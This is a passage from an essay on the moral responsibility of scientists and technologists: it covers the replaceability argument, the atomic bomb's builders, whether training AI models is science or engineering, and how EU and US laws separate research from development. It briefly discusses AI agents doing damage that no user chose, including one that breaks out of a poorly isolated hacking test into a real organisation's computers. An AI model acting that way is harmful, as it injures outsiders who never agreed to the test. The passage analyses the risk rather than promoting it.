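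The formula can also mislead. It counts h × d as prevented harm, which is right only if the harm starts later without also ending later. If people need ten years of experience with a technology to make it safe, a two-year delay postpones the harm without reducing it. But a delay can also give others time to prepare, as with the bird-flu pause, and Douglas pointed out that small delays can add up because later discoveries build on earlier ones. The replacement may also be more careful than the builder, which would make s negative and give her another reason to refuse.

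A builder's success may also help her rivals by showing them that the technology can be built, and perhaps how. If so, we can't infer how long they would have taken without her from how soon they followed her.

### The builders of the atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb started with a version of the replaceability argument, because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, said in a 1989 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*) that he had thought of the bomb early in 1939 and agonised for months over whether to work on it. When he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, he was told to follow his conscience, though Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland persuaded Rotblat to go ahead, in the hope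 that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

This was a reasonable argument even though Germany never built a bomb. Suppose facing a German bomb without an Allied one would have been twenty times as bad as building an Allied bomb unnecessarily. Then it made sense to start work if the probability of a German bomb was above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, by the same rule that toxicologists can use to weigh a missed hazard against a false alarm. But someone who relies on this argument should stop when the probability falls far enough.

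Rotblat did stop, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay on leaving the project, describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He was also troubled by the physicist Niels Bohr's warnings of an arms race. He decided to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He said in 1989 that his superior, James Chadwick, had told him this in October 1944, while The New York Review of Books traces the news to an American intelligence mission that reached Strasbourg late that year.

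His biographer writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than the moral account he published forty years later, "but no less noble". Even so, the museum describes him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

Rotblat later asked why others had stayed when fear of Germany had been their main motive too. The most common explanation he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some scientists thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought most of their colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He did not list the argument that someone else would otherwise build the bomb. His list comes from conversations and may be incomplete, but it suggests that an argument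 that persuades people to start a project may have little to do with why they continue.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb and may not have delayed it at all. Nor could it influence his colleagues as Glover hoped, because security officials forbade him to explain why he was leaving, and he had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The benefits came later, when he moved into medical physics, studied the effects of radiation on living things, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Glover's point about side effects fits his case well, although nobody could have estimated them in 1944.

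People sometimes take Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" to mean that such work is inevitable. He made it at the hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, on 13 April 1954 according to the contents list of *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002). He was discussing the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb, which a government advisory committee under him had opposed in 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him agreeing that he had signed an annex to the committee's report, which included the statement that such a bomb "should never be produced". He testified that the report's tone would have been different if the committee had known in 1949 what its members learnt by early 1951, when a much better design appeared.

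Oppenheimer was describing the attraction of a good technical problem, a motive that doesn't depend on rivals. If scientists build weapons because they enjoy solving the problems, their own choices help explain why the weapons exist, and they can't blame an unstoppable process.

Other physicists did cite rivals as a reason to build the bomb. Time reports that Luis Alvarez told the same hearing he had supported the hydrogen bomb because otherwise Americans might wake up one day to pictures of such an explosion off the coast of Siberia. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Hans Bethe said that he started work on it in 1950 mainly hoping to prove it impossible, which he said would have been the best security for the United States. Once it seemed possible, he wanted his country to have it first. By Bethe's reasoning, a better design could justifiably change someone's mind because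 it made a Soviet bomb more likely as well as an American one.

*The Franck Report* drew a different conclusion from the existence of rivals. On 1 June 1945, a committee advising the American government recommended using the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, replied with the report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), officially titled *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*. They wrote in its summary that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself "for more than a few years", because scientists elsewhere knew the facts on which it depended. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes their estimate that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years.

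The Franck Report argued that, without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed its atomic bomb. It called for a demonstration of the bomb before anyone used it on a city (Wellerstein 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report*), and warned that a surprise attack would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race" (quoted in a Stanford University timeline). So the report accepted that others would build the bomb, and argued that this made the conduct of the first country to have one more important.

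Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists rejected the proposal on 16 June. In *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, well within the Chicago scientists' estimate, but partly with information that spies had taken from the American project. Without an American bomb to copy, it would probably have needed longer.

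### Simultaneous inventions and abandoned technologies

The best evidence for inevitability is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Similarly, after Rotblat began his research on the atomic bomb in Liverpool, he learnt that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the same idea in Birmingham.

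Such lists leave out everything that only one person invented, so we can't use them to measure how common duplication is. Bethe credited Edward Teller with the crucial idea for the hydrogen bomb. He thought it was a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, and that adding more people to the project beforehand would not have helped. The Chamberlens' forceps are a more striking example, because midwives and surgeons everywhere could have used such a device, yet about a century passed before anyone else described one in print.

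People have, however, abandoned some technologies and never pursued others. The research group AI Impacts collects examples in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The first is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Other candidates are fracking, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in some countries, various weapons, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a catastrophe from AI should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building the dangerous machines.

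People may have dropped some technologies on such a list because they were expensive or worked badly, not out of restraint. AI Impacts therefore uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts only cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially and held back because of harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) is based on just three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering is also less tempting than the estimate suggests, because a country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with every other country.

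Many of the examples are local as well. A country that gives up nuclear power or genetically modified crops shows that a whole society can refuse a profitable technology, but other countries keep using it. Human cloning is better evidence of worldwide restraint. Researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, though few people may want to.

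Simultaneous inventions and abandoned technologies conflict less as evidence than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Simultaneous inventions show that individual inventors are often replaceable, but not that the invention was inevitable, since Bell and Gray were both trying to improve the telegraph in a country that would pay well for the result. Abandoned technologies show that laws, public opposition or agreement among researchers can stop people from developing something, even when no single engineer could stop it by resigning.

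If a builder thinks a technology is harmful and works on it only because others would build it anyway, a rule that stopped all the others would remove her reason for working on it. She should therefore want such a rule, and if she campaigns against it, we have good reason to doubt her excuse.

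## Is building an AI system science or technology?

An AI developer who can't excuse her work by saying that someone else would do it anyway might say instead that it is research. AI companies call many of their technical staff researchers, and those staff run experiments and publish papers. If they were only seeking knowledge, they could use some of the excuses available to Wolpert's frog biologists, but if they are developing technology, they are responsible for at least the uses they design it for.

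### The case for science

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the classic case that building AI systems is science in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They had helped to build one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems. They argued that each new program is an experiment that "poses a question to nature", and that its behaviour offers clues to the answer. Their central hypothesis was that a machine that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. That claim is true or false, and they could learn something about it even from a program that performed badly.

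This shows that programming can be a form of inquiry, but not that it always is. Someone who writes a payroll program also learns whether it runs, but she counts a crash as a failure, not an interesting result.

Newell and Simon's early programs followed rules that people had written, whereas modern AI models learn from data. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its data well, and nobody chooses them individually. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a May 2023 talk, quoted by VentureBeat, that his team had built "a process which builds the thing" rather than ChatGPT itself, and that people could study the result for years.

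Many researchers say that AI models are grown, and study them much as biologists study organisms. The title of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) is a claim about what happens inside large language models (LLMs), and it can be true whether or not it improves anyone's product.

A thing that people grow can still be an artefact. A farmer who breeds wheat doesn't design its genes, but she selects plants for their yield, and nobody could explain the new variety without mentioning what she wanted. AI developers likewise choose what a model learns from and what counts as success. The word "grown" describes how little they understand the model, not what they are trying to do. Their lack of understanding doesn't excuse them much, because someone who knows that she can't predict what she is making has a reason to be more careful.

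### Alchemy or engineering?

Critics have denied that building AI systems is science. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi told a major machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy, because people used methods without knowing why they worked. In 2023 the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert used the same word in VentureBeat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people who overrate theory were dismissing "bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy". In a talk he compared deep learning, the method behind modern AI, with the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane.

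Gilbert replied that such engineers understood the mechanisms because they had relied on natural science. He said the builders of a dam can calculate how it will behave at any size, while language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

His history is doubtful, since people built useful steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, just as Cort made good iron without chemistry. His point about size is better, because developers can often forecast a larger model's average error but may still be surprised by which tasks it can do.

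Calling deep learning "alchemy" is misleading in one respect, because the alchemists never made gold, whereas deep learning works. In both, though, practice developed faster than explanation. This is normal in a technology, but it still matters morally because engineers use explanations to predict how their products will fail.

### One training run

It is easier to tell whether building a model is science or technology if we divide the work into steps. Suppose a company trains a large language model. In practice, the steps overlap and developers repeat some of them.

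| Step | What people learn | What they make | Decisions that carry values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling experiments | How error falls as models, data and computing power grow | Small trial models | Which abilities to measure and improve |
| Data choice | Which data improve a model | A training set | Whose work to use, whether to ask permission, what to remove |
| Training | Whether the forecast was right | A model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions | Whether to create these abilities at all, and at what cost |
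| Behavioural tuning | Which methods change a model's behaviour | A usable assistant or agent | What the model should refuse, and how it should handle disputed questions |
| Evaluation | What the model can do, and how often it misbehaves | Tests, and perhaps a list of repairs | How much testing is enough, and whom the tests may endanger |
| Release | How people really use the model | A product or service | Who gets access, and with what safeguards |

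Scaling experiments are the part of building an AI system that looks most like science. Suppose a small model has an avoidable error of 1.00 with one unit of computing power, 0.80 with ten units and 0.64 with a hundred. Each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 0.8, so researchers would predict an error of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, with 10,000 units.

The company then trains the large model, and the run both tests the hypothesis and produces an artefact. As with the transistor, either can fail without the other. If the model's error is 0.50, the hypothesis was wrong, but customers may still pay for the model. The hypothesis could also be right, with an error of 0.41, and the model may still be useless for the work the company had in mind. The company's inquiry served development from the start, however, because it mainly wanted the forecast to decide whether the large model would be worth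 its cost.

Choosing data for an AI system involves ethical as well as technical judgment. A filter that removes abusive language may also remove frank writing by people who have suffered abuse. Researchers can measure which data reduce the average error, but they can't determine from that measurement whether losing that writing is acceptable.

In behavioural tuning, even the measurements depend on moral judgements. Typically, people compare a model's answers or write principles for it, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A researcher can ask a factual question about this process, such as whether a method makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests, but to count those refusals she has to decide which requests are harmless.

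Evaluation produces knowledge, but testers face the same problem of inductive risk as the toxicologists who studied dioxin. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. If testers make 300 attempts, they have about a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing it. They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers then make a million similar requests, it will happen about 1,000 times, so how many attempts are enough depends on how bad the behaviour is.

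Release most clearly belongs to development, although the company also learns a great deal from it, because users find faults that testers missed. The people those faults put at risk may not know they are involved. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), it can't take them back, just as a scientist can't withdraw what her readers have learnt.

### What researchers say they value

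AI researchers have often described their work in terms that suit science better than technology. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every property that the writers treated as desirable.

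Ninety-six of the papers presented performance as valuable, 89 generalisation (roughly, that a method works beyond the cases it learned from), 84 efficiency and 77 novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no societal need, and 98 mentioned no possible harm.

Performance and efficiency are what make a device good, so these results suggest that researchers judged machine learning largely as a technology, even when they published it as science. But a performance figure can also be evidence for a claim, such as that one method learns faster than another.

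Birhane and colleagues went further and argued that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. They also found that the share of papers with ties to companies had nearly doubled over the decade, to 79 per cent. But these ties don't show that researchers would have had other values without them. Efficiency, for example, can help a student with one laptop as well as a company with a data centre.

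The newest of these papers dates from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors about the wider effects of their work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces later NeurIPS guidance, and the 2026 paper on LLM layers includes the same wording. In this guidance, NeurIPS asks authors to discuss good and bad effects but expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications". Authors should still mention any "direct path" to a harmful use, such as from better image generators to faked pictures. This is close to the weak form of isolationism that Douglas accepted, except that authors decide how direct the path is.

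In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier study by using software to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Seven of the ten became more common in AI-related subfields. Computer-vision researchers, who try to get computers to interpret images, still emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Researchers write abstracts partly to promote their papers, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods miss subtly expressed values. The results are therefore better evidence of how researchers present their work than of what they care about.

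*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) used the field's history to argue that types of model, such as deep learning, guide what researchers do, and that social and political values help determine which type prevails. Deep learning's success in a 2012 image-recognition contest, which is commonly credited for its rise, could only show that it was the best method at what the organisers had decided to measure.

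### Where vision research leads

Computer vision is a good test of the claim that researchers can't foresee the uses of their work. Nature Asia describes a 2025 study in which Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined more than 19,000 vision papers and 23,000 patents. In a random sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. According to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, the researchers annotated 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, and concluded that the field was "not merely a neutral pursuit of knowledge".

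Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched public sources for links to military or surveillance work and found them for 44 per cent of the sponsors. About 30 per cent of the sponsors with such links did not disclose them publicly.

Neither study shows that most vision research does harm, because a program that finds tumours also extracts data about people, and a large company may sponsor a conference for reasons unrelated to its military contracts. But the patents show a route from published results to products, and a vision researcher who knows about it can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen surveillance.

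### What people in AI say about morality

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews in which AI professionals discussed such questions at length. Thirty interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. The interviewees, found through online AI events, included managers, data scientists, researchers, software engineers and a salesperson.

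Most participants agreed that AI was already affecting society, but they found it hard to say who was responsible. They most often blamed the data. One man, whom the researchers call Paul, said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI". Another, Edward, saw no moral component in AI, which he described as a collection of methods that a government could use to track dissidents or a biologist could use to monitor whales. Manish disagreed, saying that developers couldn't ignore the problem and blame the input.

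When the interviewers asked about trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, people consistently assigned responsibility for making them to somebody else. Even Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, saw his role as telling others what the choices were. Yet Erik had stopped his own company from accepting a government project to automate decisions about scholarships, because he thought it was a bad idea.

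The interviewees volunteered, and few of them seem to have built the most powerful models, so we can't treat their answers as the view of the whole field. The interviews also predate most of the AI agents now in use. Still, the answers closely resemble those of the Dutch academics who expected companies and regulators to deal with safety. But several of the interviewees were making the product themselves, so they couldn't say, as the academics could, that someone else would make it.

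### Is the mathematics neutral?

Of all the parts of AI, its mathematics has the strongest claim to being ethically neutral. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) reports that a Harvard programme had put ethics lessons into courses in every major branch of computer science except the theory of computing. Dougherty, who teaches at the US Military Academy, rejects the idea that results in this field are "ethically empty". His examples include proofs that an algorithm can't be fair in every way at once.

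To illustrate what such proofs establish, suppose a program flags prisoners it predicts will reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In both groups, the program flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly.

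| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of the harmless who are flagged | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a program that never flags anyone wrongly can equalise all three percentages.

Dougherty calls the content of such results "essentially ethical", which is too strong. The theorem is neutral in the same way as a fact about rats' livers, because the arithmetic holds even for someone who cares nothing about fairness. But people looked for the result because they did care, and anyone who uses such a program has to decide which inequality to accept.

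He is more convincing about what theory can do for honesty. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A company therefore can't truthfully promise a tool that will check every AI system for safe behaviour, though it might still prove something about a particular system.

### When the artefact acts

Defenders of neutrality have usually assumed that a tool, like a theorem, does nothing by itself. In an essay published by IEET, the philosopher John Danaher pointed out that this had been true for most of history. Every technology needed a person to conceive it, make it and use it, so there was always somebody to praise or blame. He argued that this would stop being true if a technology had preferences of its own and acted on them, and he thought AI was then almost at that point.

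AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, already do things that no user chose. So the claim that only the user acts is false, even though people still disagree about whether any AI system has preferences.

Danaher discusses the philosopher David Morrow's definition of neutrality, by which a technology is neutral if it can have bad consequences only when people have vicious preferences about using it or when decent people use it in ignorance. Morrow thought that some technologies are not neutral by this definition. For example, modern fishing equipment makes it easy for each decent fisherman to catch slightly too much, until there are no fish left.

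An agent that does damage during a harmless task seems to fail the test too, since nobody wanted the damage. A defender could reply that the user didn't know what the agent would do. Danaher worried that the exception for ignorance made neutrality too easy to establish. Agents make his worry more serious because nobody can list everything a complex agent might do, so the exception would cover almost every accident.

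We don't have to treat the agent as morally responsible to see this. If a dog bites a child, we ask the owner why the dog was loose, even though the dog acted and the owner did not. Paul told Anthis and colleagues about an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because its members couldn't find a way to make AI a moral agent. He thought they could have agreed on some basic rules anyway, and he was surely right.

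Developers have also begun to write down the values they want a model to follow, in documents that OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Pitt challenged his critics to point to the value in a drawing of a bridge, and developers of an AI model could answer by citing a passage that states one. He could still reply that the values belong to the people who wrote the passage. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li takes a similar view in a remark used as the title of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'*.

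Li's remark explains well where the values come from. But the model may not behave as its developers intended, because training can fail to produce what the document describes, just as a faulty dike fails to provide the safety its engineers wanted.

Written values also weaken the defence that a user's free choice excuses the developer. Unlike the maker of a kitchen knife, a developer who trains a model to refuse some requests has some control, though imperfect, over each use. Raymond, one of the interview participants, thought that powerful AI needed to be able to refuse because an obedient tool would let a malicious person do enormous damage.

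### Tests that can harm outsiders

Because AI systems act, even a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose a company tests how well an agent can break into computers by giving it a practice network to attack. If the company has not properly isolated that network, the agent may break into a real organisation's computers instead.

The company would run such a test only to learn about the agent, and what it learnt might be as neutral as any other fact. But running the test would have harmed people who never agreed to take part. Pollack feared something similar when he objected to putting viral DNA into a gut bacterium. An ethics committee that looks only at human subjects might miss the danger, because this kind of test has no human subjects.

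Testing a model also becomes more dangerous as the ability being tested increases. In a badly sealed test, a strong model can do much of the harm it could do after release, while a weak one can do little. But a developer who doesn't test a model will release it without knowing what it can do. Where possible, it is better to make the test safe first, as biologists do when they work with dangerous organisms.

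### Artefacts that produce knowledge

AI also blurs the distinction between inquiry and development because some AI systems produce knowledge. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, is an artefact whose predictions are claims about the world. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to find by slow experiments.

Nielsen, who doubted that people could agree on which technologies are protective, also worries about what happens if such systems speed up discovery in general. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should have, and considered taking his book on neural networks offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he argues that deeper understanding leads to more powerful technology, which lets individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. He fears that somebody will eventually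 find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure with which a few ordinary people could cause a catastrophe. Superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would probably lead to such a discovery sooner.

Nielsen thinks keeping such a system under control would not solve the problem, because the system would still give its user great power, and that user might belong to a doomsday cult.

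The pace of discovery matters because defences take time to prepare. Suppose researchers make one dangerous discovery every ten years, and people need six years to prepare a defence against each. They are ready four years before the next danger appears. If AI triples the pace of discovery but not of preparation, a new danger appears every three years and four months, and people who can prepare only one defence at a time fall further behind with each one. If AI also cuts preparation to two years, they keep up. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up defences as much as dangers. Some defences need laws, factories or medical trials, which more intelligence may not speed up.

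The same obstacles could slow discovery. Nielsen acknowledges that scientists must observe many facts that they can't deduce, some of them over long periods. He expects AI to remove many of these bottlenecks and new ones to appear. He also offers no detailed proof that recipes for ruin exist. He explains that any recipe he could describe today would not need a superhuman intelligence to discover, and that publishing it would be reckless. This is a fair explanation, but it leaves sceptics with little to examine except his judgement about how many surprises remain in nature.

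Even so, his argument limits how far a builder can rely on the unpredictability of research. Like the frog biologists, someone who builds a system to speed up science can't foresee which discoveries will result, but she can foresee that many will come sooner, because that is the system's purpose.

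## Where do laws and professional codes separate research from development?

A training run can be both research and product development, but many rules treat the two differently, so lawmakers have had to define the difference. Some of their tests depend on the purpose of the work, some on the kind of thing it produces, and several of the newest on whether anyone has released it.

### Discoveries and inventions

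A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making or selling her invention for a limited time. Under Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, the treaty behind European patents, discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods are not inventions. The exclusion covers them only "as such", so someone who finds that a mould kills bacteria can't patent that fact, but she may be able to patent a drug based on it.

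American courts had to apply a similar rule to genes. The company Myriad Genetics had located and patented two genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating a stretch of natural DNA does not make it an invention. The court did allow patents on complementary DNA, a version of a gene that laboratories make without the parts that don't code for protein. European Union law, by contrast, allows isolated human genes to be patented as inventions even if their structure is identical to the natural one.

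Patent law separates discoveries from inventions, but this distinction does little to support Wolpert's argument because it concerns ownership. One reason to exclude discoveries from patents is that other researchers need to use them, which doesn't show that discoverers have no duties.

### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. According to the Act's explanatory recital, this second exclusion covers "product-oriented research" (AI Act Explorer).

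The first exclusion depends on why a system was made, and the second on its stage of development. Linguists who build a model only to study how languages change can stay outside the Act as long as they use it only for that. A company building a translation service is outside the Act until it launches the service, although its purpose is commercial. If it tests the system in real-world conditions before the launch, it has to follow the Act's separate provisions for such tests.

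Neither exclusion covers every AI system that a scientist uses. If a historian uses a commercial chatbot to search an archive, the chatbot's provider keeps its duties. The recital also states that all research should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards" (AI Act Explorer). EU legislators therefore relied on universities and professional bodies to deal with many of the ethical questions that the Act leaves out.

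A company that both studies and sells its models can rarely use the first exclusion, because "sole" rules out mixed purposes. It can use the second, but it is less clear than it seems when that exclusion ends. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how the Act applies when a company uses a model itself before selling it, or without ever selling it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use to someone else "or for own use in the Union". The exclusion may therefore end when a company's European staff start using a new model for their ordinary work, even if no customer has seen it.

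Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open, but he reads the Act as covering systems used internally unless the company developed and deployed them solely for scientific research. A model that helps a company's researchers build its next model is a difficult case. They may fairly call their work research, but it also has a commercial purpose if the company plans to sell the result.

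The second exclusion also gives the largest developers less freedom than it seems to. Pistillo notes that the Act and its code of practice require providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess that risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. A company that intends to release such a model therefore has duties while it is still developing it.

The EU used the same boundary when it amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It stops them from marketing a system or putting it into service if they intend it to make the banned material. It also applies if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made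 to produce that material and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The makers of rifles and lorries keep part of the moral responsibility on much the same grounds.

### Software and information

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, distinguishes artefacts from knowledge. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. According to a recital reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Under the same recital, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover media files, e-books or "the mere source code of software".

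The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text published in 2024 gave the date as 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.

The directive treats software as a product but its source code, the text that programmers write, as information. The European Commission's original proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, explained that software can cause damage "through its execution", whereas source code is "pure information". If an e-book on mushrooms describes a deadly species as edible, a reader who is poisoned can't use the directive against the publisher. If a faulty app makes the same mistake about a mushroom she photographs, she probably can use it against the developer.

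The definition of a product also includes digital manufacturing files, as the European Parliament notes in its summary. These files contain instructions for a machine, such as a 3D printer, to make an object. A drawing of the same object in an e-book would be information, even if it gave the same measurements. The important difference seems to be whether a machine acts on the file or a person reads it and decides what to do.

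A model's weights are harder to classify, and the recital does not mention them. They are a list of numbers, but nobody reads them to learn something, and they are useful only when a computer runs them, so they are more like software than an e-book.

### American laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws about the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

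| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| What makes someone a frontier developer | Training a frontier model, or starting to | The same | The same |
| When a developer must publish a report on a model | On or before deploying it | The same | The same |
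| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Exemption for academic research | None | Accredited colleges and universities in New York | None |

The dates come from law firms' summaries, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits.

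Under these laws, a person becomes a frontier developer by training a model, even if she does it out of pure curiosity and never shows it to anyone. She would have few duties in that case. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), she would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She would have to publish a report about the model, including its intended uses, only when she deployed it, meaning made it available to others.

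Large developers have duties even if they never release anything. They must regularly send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a subject on which the EU Act is unclear. In New York and Illinois, they must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model. The three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Legislators who thought that only use matters would have had no reason to include development and storage.

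Some parts of these laws are more lenient toward developers. None of the laws counts a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. This resembles the claim that a builder's contribution matters only if it makes a difference. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. The developer can therefore still argue that a user freely chose to cause the harm, but this defence does not succeed automatically.

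Of the three, only New York has an academic exemption, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes as a difference from California. The exemption applies to colleges and universities "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. A university that later sold a model would presumably lose the exemption for the sale.

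The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no such exemption, but it protects research by not counting a model as deployed when it is given to outsiders who are mainly "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. California and New York have the same exception for developing and evaluating, without the word "researching".

Federal law could still override all three. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the states. It would also stop states from adding certain duties of their own. However, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast,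 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws survive.

### Professional codes

Professional bodies can avoid some of these difficulties because they set standards for people and papers, and don't have to classify products. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics is written for students and teachers as well as working engineers. Under the code, they should all avoid harm, evaluate the risks of computer systems thoroughly, and try to undo or reduce any harm they cause by accident. The code has no exemption for research, so these duties apply even to a scientist who is only trying to understand something.

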